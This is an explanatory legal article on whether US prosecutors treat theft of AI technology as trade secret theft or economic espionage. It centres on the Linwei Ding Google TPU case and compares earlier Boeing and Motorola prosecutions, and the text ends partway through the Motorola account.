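# AI model theft in law: trade secret crime or national security offense

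## What separates a trade secret crime from a national security offense?

AI model theft means taking the technology behind an advanced artificial intelligence system without permission. The thief may be an employee, an outside hacker or a company, and may want money, a head start in business or the favor of a foreign government. American prosecutors can treat the theft as a crime against the company that owned the technology or as an offense against national security. So far they have mostly charged trade secret theft, which is a property crime, and have sometimes added economic espionage, which is trade secret theft for the benefit of a foreign government. They have not used the laws that protect military secrets.

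The choice of charge determines what a prosecutor has to prove and how long a thief can spend in prison. It can also determine whether a conviction survives. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, but in August the judge set aside the espionage part of the verdict.

### What a thief can take from an AI developer

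An AI developer has several kinds of secrets. Its researchers write training code, the programs that feed data to a model and adjust it. Its engineers design chips, data centers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Its staff also know which experiments succeeded and which failed, and a rival who learns of the failures can avoid repeating them. Finally, training produces the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

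Ding took more than two thousand pages of engineering material and uploaded them to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins them into a supercomputer. The department did not describe any model weights among them. Documents like these can save a competitor a lot of time, but the competitor still has to build the machine and train a model on it.

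Stolen weights take far less work to use. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, in principle on the day the file arrives, and can train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the theft for some time. A judge can order the thief to return the file but cannot be sure that no other copy exists. The thief's gain is limited, since a large model needs expensive hardware and newer models soon overtake it, but the thief does not have to repeat the research.

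### Why ordinary theft law did not fit

Copying was a problem for prosecutors before AI model theft. Until 1996, federal prosecutors charging the theft of business information relied mainly on a 1930s law against moving stolen "goods, wares, or merchandise" across state lines. The House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), a report on the bill that became the new statute, cites *United States v. Brown*, a 1991 ruling in which an appeals court confined the old law to physical things. The report also notes that hundreds of pages could by then fit on a diskette in a coat pocket.

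Senator Arlen Specter, a sponsor of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, described another obstacle in the Congressional Record (1996). Theft usually requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, but someone who copies software leaves the owner with full use of it and only reduces its value. Congress therefore included copying, downloading, uploading and transmitting in the Act, alongside stealing and carrying away. The Act created two offenses, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage.

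### The definition both crimes share

Under section 1839 of the federal criminal code, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets out, a trade secret can be almost any financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any medium. Programs and codes are on the list. Two conditions narrow it:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
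- The information derives independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known to other people who could profit from it, and those people could not readily find it out by proper means.

The House committee wrote that an owner's precautions can be "reasonable" without including every conceivable step. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a guide to the Act, lists kinds of precautions that courts have accepted, such as confidentiality agreements, locked rooms and need-to-know access. In a case about tire-making machines, the appeals court held that a jury could find Goodyear's precautions sufficient because the company had a fence around its factory, a security checkpoint and a ban on visitors' photographs.

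Congress changed the test for economic value in 2016 from whether "the public" knew the information to whether people who could make money from it did. A technique that every competitor already uses therefore fails the test, even if the general public has never heard of it.

Whether information is a trade secret depends on the owner's precautions and the market advantage that comes from keeping it secret. A prosecutor does not have to show that the information could be used to hurt anyone, or that a government official ever marked it secret.

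### Theft of trade secrets

The current wording of the two crimes appears in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it. To convict someone of theft of trade secrets under section 1832, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. the information was a trade secret;
2. it related to a product or service that someone used, or intended to use, in interstate or foreign commerce;
3. the defendant knowingly stole it, copied or passed it on without authorization, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it;
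4. the defendant intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner;
5. the defendant intended or knew that the offense would injure an owner.

The last two elements concern the defendant's state of mind. The prosecutor need not prove malice or that the owner actually lost money. It is enough, as the House committee put it, that the defendant "was aware to a practical certainty" of some disadvantage to the owner. The defendant must also have intended someone to gain economically, which can be the thief or a competitor. An employee who published a secret purely out of conviction, wanting nobody to earn anything from it, would therefore have a real defense.

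In 2012, a federal appeals court in *United States v. Aleynikov* read the commerce element to cover only secrets about products that a company sold or meant to sell. Congress rewrote the clause later that year to cover products and services "used in" commerce, which helps a firm that runs a program in-house and never sells it.

Courts have also disagreed about how much the defendant must know. The Justice Department holds that a defendant must know the information is proprietary but need not know that it meets the legal definition of a trade secret. Some judges have set a higher bar, requiring the defendant to know that the information had the general attributes of a trade secret. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2023 appeals court ruling, *United States v. You*, that comes close to the department's view.

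Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalty as the completed crime. Several appeals courts have held that for either charge the material need not be a real trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was, although one court expressed doubts about attempts to sell information that was already public.

### Economic espionage

Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers the same trade secrets and forbids the same acts as trade secret theft. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove a link to commerce, an intent to injure the owner or an intended economic benefit, but must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

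The word "benefit" is broad here. The House Judiciary Committee wanted it to include reputational, strategic and tactical advantage as well as money. No benefit has to result, because the crime depends on what the defendant intended or knew.

The beneficiary is harder to establish. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. The U.S. Code defines a foreign instrumentality as an agency, institution, company or other body that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A private company abroad without such ties does not qualify, so an engineer who steals chip designs for a foreign start-up of this kind commits theft of trade secrets, even if the start-up's home country is hostile to the United States.

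The definition is still wider than others in American law. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* contrasts it with the statute on the immunity of foreign states, under which a company counts as a state's instrumentality only if the state directly owns a majority of it. A company can therefore have close enough ties to a government to be charged with economic espionage without qualifying for immunity under that statute. The steelmaker Pangang was in roughly that position when an appeals court ruled against it in 2021.

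The statute lists fewer elements for economic espionage than for theft of trade secrets, but I don't think that makes it the easier charge to prove, and most prosecutors would agree. Evidence that an employee copied files is usually on the employer's own servers, while evidence of a foreign body's ties to its government, and of what the employee knew about them, may be abroad.

### The maximum penalties

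| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Prison, individual | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine, individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Fine, organization | $5 million, or three times the value of the secret to the organization, if greater | $10 million, or three times the value of the secret to the organization, if greater |

The prison terms apply to each count, and a general federal rule allows any of these fines to rise to twice the gain or loss from the offense. A secret's value to the organization that stole it includes the research and other costs that the organization avoided, so an expensive technology can carry the same maximum fine under either crime. The two maximums become equal once the secret is worth more than about $3.3 million to the organization, because three times its value then exceeds $10 million. Economic espionage still carries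 heavier penalties for individuals. All of these penalties are maximums, and the actual sentence depends largely on the federal sentencing guidelines.

Both crimes apply to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organization, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the offense in the United States.

### The owner's own lawsuit

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court over misappropriation, without waiting for a prosecutor. Misappropriation covers acquiring a secret by improper means, as well as disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. According to the Congressional Research Service, a successful owner may obtain court orders against the defendant, double damages and attorneys' fees, and in some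 circumstances a judge can order the seizure of material before trial. These suits cannot lead to a prison sentence, and the owner does not have to show a foreign link. They share weaknesses that the House committee noticed in state-law suits in 1996. A money judgment is worth little against a defendant without assets or a foreign government with few assets in the United States, and private companies lack the FBI's investigative powers.

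### Offenses against the state

National security offenses protect a government interest directly. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who gather or pass on national defense information, and separate laws protect particular kinds of classified information. Export control law makes it a crime to send listed goods, software or technology abroad without a required government license. Another law punishes people who act in the United States for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors can often bring this charge alongside economic espionage. None of these offenses depends on a loss to a private owner, so a manufacturer can commit a crime by shipping its own controlled chips abroad without a required license.

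### Where economic espionage sits

These laws are easiest to sort by what the prosecutor, or the owner who sues, must prove. If an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a rival company, the case against her rests on injury to her employer. If she gives them to a foreign ministry's laboratory, a prosecutor can build the case on the benefit to that foreign state, regardless of the effect on her employer's profits. If the government has classified the weights or requires a license to export them, the case can rest on her breach of that rule, even if her employer approved the transfer.

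Economic espionage combines elements of both kinds of law. The foreign beneficiary comes from national security law, but the thing stolen must still be a trade secret, as in an ordinary commercial dispute. Suppose a developer leaves valuable weights on an unprotected server and a foreign intelligence service downloads them. The foreign state benefits and the damage to the country may be serious, but the completed theft is not economic espionage, because a developer that took no reasonable measures to protect the weights had no trade secret.

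Congress treated foreign theft separately because, as the House Judiciary Committee wrote, the nation's economic interests "are a part of its national security interests". The committee's members believed that, with the Cold War over, economic superiority was becoming as important as military superiority and intelligence services were starting to target companies. Louis Freeh, then FBI director, testified that the bureau was investigating reports of economic espionage by people or organizations from 23 countries, including some U.S. military allies.

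In the Senate, Specter and Herbert Kohl began with two bills, one against theft by anyone and one against theft for foreign governments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Industrial Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) describes the foreign-government bill as carrying enhanced penalties. Specter later combined the bills. The House committee had meanwhile drafted a single offense with two alternative intents, punishable by up to 25 years if the thief meant to benefit a foreign state and up to 15 years otherwise. The final law has two separate crimes with shorter maximum sentences.

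The security argument also extended beyond foreign governments. Clinton (1996) wrote in *Statement on Signing the Economic Espionage Act of 1996* that both economic espionage and trade secret theft threatened national security. The House committee warned that industrial espionage differs sharply from classic espionage because the term also covers two American firms spying on each other's bids. It cited an industry survey in which foreign nationals were involved in only 21 percent of the incidents where the perpetrators' nationality was known. Congress responded to the foreign threat with a longer sentence and a broader concept of benefit, but it kept the same definition of a trade secret for everyone.

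## What happened in the case of the Google engineer?

In *United States v. Ding*, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for the same copying. The jury and the judge agreed that he had stolen trade secrets from Google, but disagreed about whether he had meant to help the Chinese government when he stole them. The judge decided the question of intent mainly by comparing dates.

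Ding is a Chinese national who came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that coordinate them. His employment agreement allowed him to use these documents only for Google's benefit.

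### The uploads

Ding started copying on May 21, 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the second and fuller of the two indictments in the case, describes his method. He pasted the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, even though Google monitored transfers out of its network. He kept uploading at intervals until May 2, 2023, and Google did not discover the uploads until the end of that year.

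The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. Many concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for its own data centers. Ding took the chip's instruction sets and internal specifications, including details of its main processor, its access to memory and the links between chips. He also took designs for the machines that hold TPUs and for the software that divides work among them.

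Ding also copied designs for the machines and software that Google builds to connect thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), another kind of AI chip, which Google buys from an outside company. The rest of the material covered the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed component that moves data quickly across large networks. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google wanted some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

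Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. They mentioned Google's Gemini AI models only as an example of what the chips train and run.

### Two start-ups in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Rongshu wanted to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google.

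Ding traveled to China in late October 2022 and stayed until March 25, 2023. From about December, he joined meetings at which Rongshu tried to raise money, and he never told Google about his involvement. On April 17, 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer.

By then Ding was also setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he was acting as its chief executive by the end of May 2023. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks to the thousands of chips in a data center. Prosecutors called Google's system the "brain" of its data centers.

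At the trial, prosecutors linked the uploads to these two ventures. They said Ding uploaded roughly 50 of the trade secret documents around the time he joined Rongshu, and a second batch around the time he founded Zhisuan with Rongshu's chief executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

Zhisuan won a place in MiraclePlus, a Chinese program for start-ups, and in November 2023 Ding signed over seven percent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. On November 24 he presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. A few days later he sent a company chat group a document about Google's computing platform, which included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do so.

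All of this concerned private money. The evidence about the Chinese state began in the autumn of 2023, and prosecutors listed three items in the superseding indictment:

- On November 17, Ding circulated a presentation that cited national policies in favor of AI, including a 2017 notice from China's State Council that called for high-performance computing infrastructure.
- In December, he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai. The Chinese government sponsors such programs to draw researchers and their knowledge from abroad, with salaries, research funds or laboratory space. Ding wrote that his product would help China to match the international level in computing infrastructure.
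- In a memo dated December 14, Zhisuan planned to market its services to government agencies and universities that the state controls.

According to the Justice Department, prosecutors also presented evidence at trial that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips.

### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator on December 8 that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He also signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy of non-public Google information in his possession, but he did not mention the earlier uploads.

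On December 14 he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7. He emailed his resignation on December 26. Less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the affidavit, he downloaded the stolen documents from the first cloud account to his own computer.

Google learned of the Beijing presentation at the end of the month. It cut off Ding's network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also watched camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

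The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight. According to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the warrant concerned allegations of both trade secret theft and economic espionage. Investigators were therefore already considering the foreign government charge, although prosecutors left it out of their first indictment.

### From four counts to fourteen

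The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), dated March 5, contained four counts of theft of trade secrets. Two covered versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, one covered GPU systems, and one covered the cluster management software. Prosecutors charged only these four counts in 2024, though some reporters later dated all fourteen counts, or all seven theft counts, to that year.

In February 2025 prosecutors replaced the first indictment. They sorted the material into seven categories, now including the SmartNIC, and charged each category once as theft and once as economic espionage. They also added the passage about the policy presentation, the talent program and the Zhisuan memo. Those three items were supposed to connect Ding to the Chinese state, but they all dated from November or December 2023, and all fourteen counts covered the period from early June 2022 to April 17, 2023. This gap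 was visible in the indictment almost a year before the trial.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the case. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria indicated that he would probably refuse. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that he also said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have pursued the case if it had involved a different country.

Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges in June 2025. Ding's lawyers had argued that the word "espionage" implies a foreign government behind the theft, and that a government cannot benefit from secrets nobody has disclosed to it. Chhabria rejected both arguments, as Courthouse News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. He held that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, or the thief to hand anything over. A prosecutor can therefore charge someone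 whom the FBI stops before delivery, but then has to prove that person's intent without a delivery as evidence.

In the same ruling, Chhabria accepted one of the prosecutors' theories of Ding's intent as sufficient for an indictment, namely that Ding meant to provide services directly to government bodies. He relied on an internal company memo about marketing to public universities and municipal governments, apparently the one from December 14, 2023. He was doubtful about the other theories, that Ding knew of China's national AI plans and wanted to advance them. He wrote that prosecutors would have to prove an intent to benefit the Chinese government and "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests".

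A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a crime, so the date of the memo did not stop the case at that stage. The date mattered much more once prosecutors had presented their evidence.

### How much did he take?

Published figures for the theft range from 105 to 14,000, mostly because sources counted different things. Prosecutors alleged the theft of more than 500 unique files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. They later put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Bloomberg Government's report from the first day of the trial says 14,000 files, but this is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

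Much of this material was confidential but not part of the charges. The jury had to decide about 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's figure of more than two thousand pages probably refers to the same documents, since the department described the pages as containing trade secrets, but its announcement did not connect the two figures.

### The trial

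The trial opened in San Francisco on January 12, 2026. Ding's lawyers focused on the definition of a trade secret, which applies to both types of charge. If the documents did not meet it, the jury had to acquit him on all fourteen counts, whatever he had planned to do in China. One of his lawyers, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn a company's rules for its employees into criminal law.

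The defense attacked every part of the definition. Krsulich said that much of the technology was no longer secret because Google had published it in patents. She compared the information to a single piece of a complicated puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars that Google had invested in its data centers. She also pointed out that someone at Google had labeled a picture of a cartoon "Confidential".

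Her colleague Grant Fondo returned to Google's precautions in his closing argument, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and Fondo said nobody seemed to understand the labeling system.

The figure of 160,000 was awkward for prosecutors, who had alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work required them. But Google had posted guards, required badges and two-factor logins, monitored transfers, limited network access from certain countries and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. The law requires reasonable measures, and a very large company can take them while many of its staff have access. The argument about patents could have been stronger for some documents than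 for others, because a patent may reveal the general design of a chip but leave out details that an engineer would need to build it. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered stolen trade secrets.

Prosecutors used expert witnesses to answer the argument about value. Assistant U.S. Attorney Molly Priedeman told the jury that these experts had said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. She also compared the dates of his uploads with his business activities. She said that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors in China asked for more technical detail.

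Fondo replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell what he had copied, and that the government was asking jurors to speculate. Neither crime requires the thief to use what he has stolen, so this argument could not defeat the charges by itself. But without a sale or delivery, prosecutors had to prove Ding's intentions from circumstantial evidence. Priedeman's timeline was good evidence that Ding was copying for his business, but much weaker evidence that he was copying for a government.

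On January 29 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Chhabria let him remain free until sentencing.

### The theft convictions survive

In February, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him on every count or order a new trial. A federal judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have found that the evidence proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge must view the evidence in the way most favorable to the prosecution.

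Chhabria denied most of the defense's requests. In mid-June, he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*. On June 29, he upheld the seven theft convictions and postponed his decision on economic espionage.

Judge Chhabria wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Theft of trade secrets requires this kind of intent. It doesn't rule out economic espionage, since a thief can hope to both enrich himself and help a government. But it was enough for the judge to explain the thefts without any involvement by the Chinese government.

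### Why the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage

On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts. At hearings in May and June, the judge had shown his doubts by pressing the prosecutors about the order of events.

His reasoning begins with the premise that the thief's intent or knowledge matters at the time he steals the secret. Suppose an engineer copies a design to start a company and decides six months later to look for customers in a government ministry. Her later decision does not change why she copied the design.

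The judge then asked when Ding had committed the charged thefts. Each upload was a theft as soon as he made it, because he had copied the documents without permission. The period in the indictment ended on April 17, 2023, so the prosecutors had to prove his state of mind on or before that date.

The prosecutors' evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023, at least four months after the last charged theft. At the June hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this evidence what Ding had intended in the spring, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. In his order, which Mint quotes, he concluded that no rational jury could have found from the evidence that Ding, when he made the uploads, either meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would.

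The December 2023 download might have saved the charge. By then Ding had circulated his presentation on national policy and was seeking a place in the talent program. If the download was itself a theft of trade secrets, the theft and the alleged intent happened at about the same time.

Chhabria doubted that it was. He said in May that each upload had taken different information out of Google, but that the download only moved documents Ding had already stolen "to a different medium". Prosecutor Roland Chang answered that the uploads and the download were separate instances of the same crime. In June, Priedeman called them different means of committing one crime in a continuing course of conduct. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because Chang treated the download as a new offense with its own intent and Priedeman treated it as the last part of an old one.

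The judge's doubt on this point is open to question. Congress listed downloading and copying in the statute alongside stealing, and also made it a crime to possess a trade secret knowing it was stolen. The prosecutors used all of these verbs in the indictment. Ding's laptop held a new copy in December, and a new copy can do new harm, especially on a computer that its owner is about to take abroad. Still, it seems odd to say that a thief steals a document again every time he moves it between his own devices.

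Chhabria's other objection is much harder to answer. He told the prosecutors that, whatever the statute allows, they had not argued to the jury that Ding committed theft of trade secrets in December 2023. Fondo said the prosecutors could have solved the problem with a few sentences at the trial. The indictment supports Chhabria's objection, because none of the fourteen counts extends past April 2023. A court cannot uphold a conviction based on a different theft that the prosecutors never asked the jury to consider.

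Ding also uploaded additional files from Google's network on December 2, 2023, which was within the relevant period. The objection that he had already stolen the files does not apply to this upload. Prosecutors described it in both indictments but did not base a count on it or allege that the files contained trade secrets. If they did contain trade secrets, this upload was probably the most promising basis for an espionage charge.

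The later evidence did not persuade Chhabria either. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

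This is a more debatable ground for acquittal than the dates. A person who hopes to sell a supercomputer to a state institute wants to make money, but he normally also expects the institute to get a useful supercomputer. In 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted that a plan to serve government bodies could satisfy the statute even if Ding disclosed no secrets to them. The judge could acquit on the dates alone, but if prosecutors had properly charged a theft in December 2023, the case might have depended on whether selling to a government counts as benefiting it.

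### The government's answer that there was one plan

The prosecutors did not accept that Ding's intentions had changed. Casey Boome argued in June that a reasonable jury could find that by May 2022 Ding had already conceived the plan he later carried out, which was to make his company successful by working with Chinese state bodies. On this view, the talent program and the Zhisuan memo were late stages of the plan and showed what he had wanted from the beginning.

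Juries can properly infer a defendant's intent from what happened after the crime, and they often do, because defendants rarely write down their intentions at the time. Ding was looking for work in the Chinese technology industry when the uploads began, and Chinese policy openly encouraged the kind of computing infrastructure he wanted to build. A juror might reasonably think that someone planning an AI supercomputer in China would have considered the state as a customer or sponsor early on.

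The known facts from 2022 do not fit a single plan well. Zhisuan did not yet exist when Ding made his first uploads, and a few weeks later he was discussing a job at someone else's company. He changed course at least once, from executive at Rongshu to founder of his own firm. In their timeline, prosecutors connected his uploads with questions from investors, but they did not show a comparable connection with any request from a state body. He may have thought of the government as a customer in May 2022, but the reported evidence does not establish that he did.

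Ding's clumsiness also counted against the government's theory. The judge called his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026), two practicing lawyers, see the case as an example of how timing and a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Ding seems to have improvised much of what he did between May 2022 and December 2023, so it is difficult to treat his behavior at the end of that period as carrying out a plan made at the start.

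The prosecutors could also have relied on Ding's knowledge, because the statute covers a thief who merely knows that a foreign government will benefit. But they would still have had to show what he knew by April 2023. His general awareness that China wanted a strong AI industry comes close to the theory that Chhabria had called dubious in 2025, since it concerns a benefit to the country and not specifically to its government.

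The judge's account of Ding's intentions is the more convincing one, but twelve jurors accepted the other, and it is harder to say whether any rational juror would have had to reject it. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes Judge Chhabria as calling this "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element.

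### The appeals

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding for the theft convictions to one day less than twelve months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Either side can appeal the part of the outcome it lost to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

The government can appeal the acquittal because Chhabria waited until after the jury had convicted. The Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offense, so the case is over if a jury acquits, or if a judge acquits for lack of evidence before the jury reaches a verdict. In *United States v. Wilson* (1975), the Supreme Court explained that when the jury has already convicted, an appeals court that disagrees with the judge can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

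The Ninth Circuit would review the evidence without deferring to Chhabria's conclusion. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the evidence is sufficient if any rational juror, viewing it in the light most favorable to the prosecution, could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. This test favors the side defending the jury's verdict, which on the espionage counts is the government, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is misleading when it describes the standard for such an appeal as demanding.

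The prosecutors would still need evidence from which a juror could infer Ding's intent in the spring of 2023 without guessing. The argument about the December download would probably help them less. Even if the Ninth Circuit decided that a second copy can be a second theft, the prosecutors would have to show that they had presented that theft to the jury. If they won, the court could restore the espionage convictions, and Ding would face a new sentencing for crimes with a higher maximum penalty.

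Ding has also appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October when the State Department sanctioned his business network. If he argues that the evidence of theft was too weak, he will face the same *Jackson* test, this time with the jury's verdict against him. Winning on that argument would end the theft charges permanently. If he instead persuaded the Ninth Circuit that the judge had made a serious legal error, such as giving a wrong jury instruction, he would normally get a new trial.

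The Justice Department did not say in August whether it would appeal, and MLex mentioned only Ding's appeal in October. The government normally has 30 days to appeal after the order it wants to challenge or the defendant's own notice of appeal, whichever is later, so Ding's appeal may have given prosecutors more time to decide.

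## How have other thefts of AI and sensitive technology been prosecuted?

Ding was not the first engineer to face economic espionage charges without proof that a foreign government had asked for the files. Federal courts have upheld such charges against a Boeing engineer and a chemist, but rejected them against a Motorola engineer and a Chinese chip maker. In July 2026 prosecutors dropped them against a Chinese steelmaker mid-trial. Few of the earlier cases involved AI, but prosecutors had to prove the same elements.

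The first element in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, is that the defendant intended or knew of a foreign benefit. Defendants rarely admit this, so most of the cases depend on what a judge or jury may infer from letters, contracts and travel.

### Boeing: old letters and newer files

Dongfan Chung analyzed stresses on the front section of the space shuttle, first for Rockwell and then for Boeing. In September 2006, federal agents found about 300,000 pages of company documents at his home, most of them in binders in a storage area under the house. He said he was planning to write a book. He had been throwing other documents away between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers.

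His link to the Chinese state was correspondence from the 1980s. A manager at a Chinese aviation trading company asked him for information on how aircraft and armed helicopters wear out, and an aviation ministry factory gave him a list of questions. He sent back answers and 27 manuals. In 1987 an aviation official, Gu Weihao, invited him to a meeting in Guangzhou and suggested cover stories for the trip. Gu also told him to pass information through Chi Mak, a naval contractor's engineer who was later convicted of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

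The law gave prosecutors five years to bring charges, so they had to prove crimes committed after February 6, 2003. By then Gu's last known request was almost fifteen years old. There was no direct evidence that Chung handed over anything on his trip to China in December 2003.

The Ninth Circuit still upheld the convictions in *United States v. Chung*. Judge Graber (2011) wrote for the court that a rational judge or jury could infer from Chung's history of supplying China that his intent had persisted. Chung had lectured Chinese engineers on the shuttle in 2001. He downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications just before a trip to China in 2002, then downloaded more in 2003 and spent weeks indexing them. One of the documents had Chi Mak's name and telephone numbers on it.

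Graber also wrote that to convict Chung of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors had to show that a Chinese official directed or controlled him, but that his own intent was enough for economic espionage. That distinction supports Judge Chhabria's 2025 ruling that Ding could face trial even if no government had sponsored his thefts.

The court found too little evidence that Chung was still conspiring with Gu after February 2003, because Gu had retired and nobody knew what Chung had written to him that month. It did find that Chung's conspiracy with Chi Mak continued, because Chung was still collecting the kind of material the two had agreed to send.

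If the government appeals Ding's acquittal, *Chung* will be binding precedent, but it may help prosecutors less than it first appears. Chung's dealings with officials came before the charged conduct, and someone who has supplied information to a government for years may well keep similar files for the same reason. Ding's interest in state customers appeared after the charged uploads, so it is weaker evidence of his motive when he made them.

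The charges also differed. Prosecutors accused Chung of possessing trade secrets, which he kept until the day of the search. Ding still had Google's documents in December 2023, so a possession charge covering that month might have avoided the argument about the download.

Chung's case also shows how a prosecutor has to present a security matter under a trade secret law. His house contained papers on the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber, and in 1985 he had described shuttle information as classified. But the six economic espionage counts rested on six other documents, two about the Delta IV rocket and four about a shuttle antenna that NASA never installed. Two of the antenna documents listed tasks and the hours each would take. A Boeing engineer testified that a competitor could learn from them how Boeing worked and what its work cost, and the court reasoned that the competitor could then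 underbid Boeing.

At Chung's sentencing, the trial judge said he could not "put a price tag" on national security and wanted to tell China to "stop sending your spies here," according to the Justice Department (2012). He gave Chung 188 months in prison, nearly sixteen years, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the sentence.

### Motorola: a link to the military, but the wrong technology

Hanjuan Jin had closer contact with a foreign military than Ding did, and a judge still acquitted her of economic espionage. She was a software engineer at Motorola who worked on iDEN, a mobile network that let phones double as walkie-talkies. During a long medical leave, she arranged to work for Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed telecommunications technology for the Chinese armed forces. In February 2007, she returned to Chicago, bought a one-way ticket to China and downloaded thousands of Motorola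 documents in a few days. Customs officers stopped her at the airport with the documents and $31,000.

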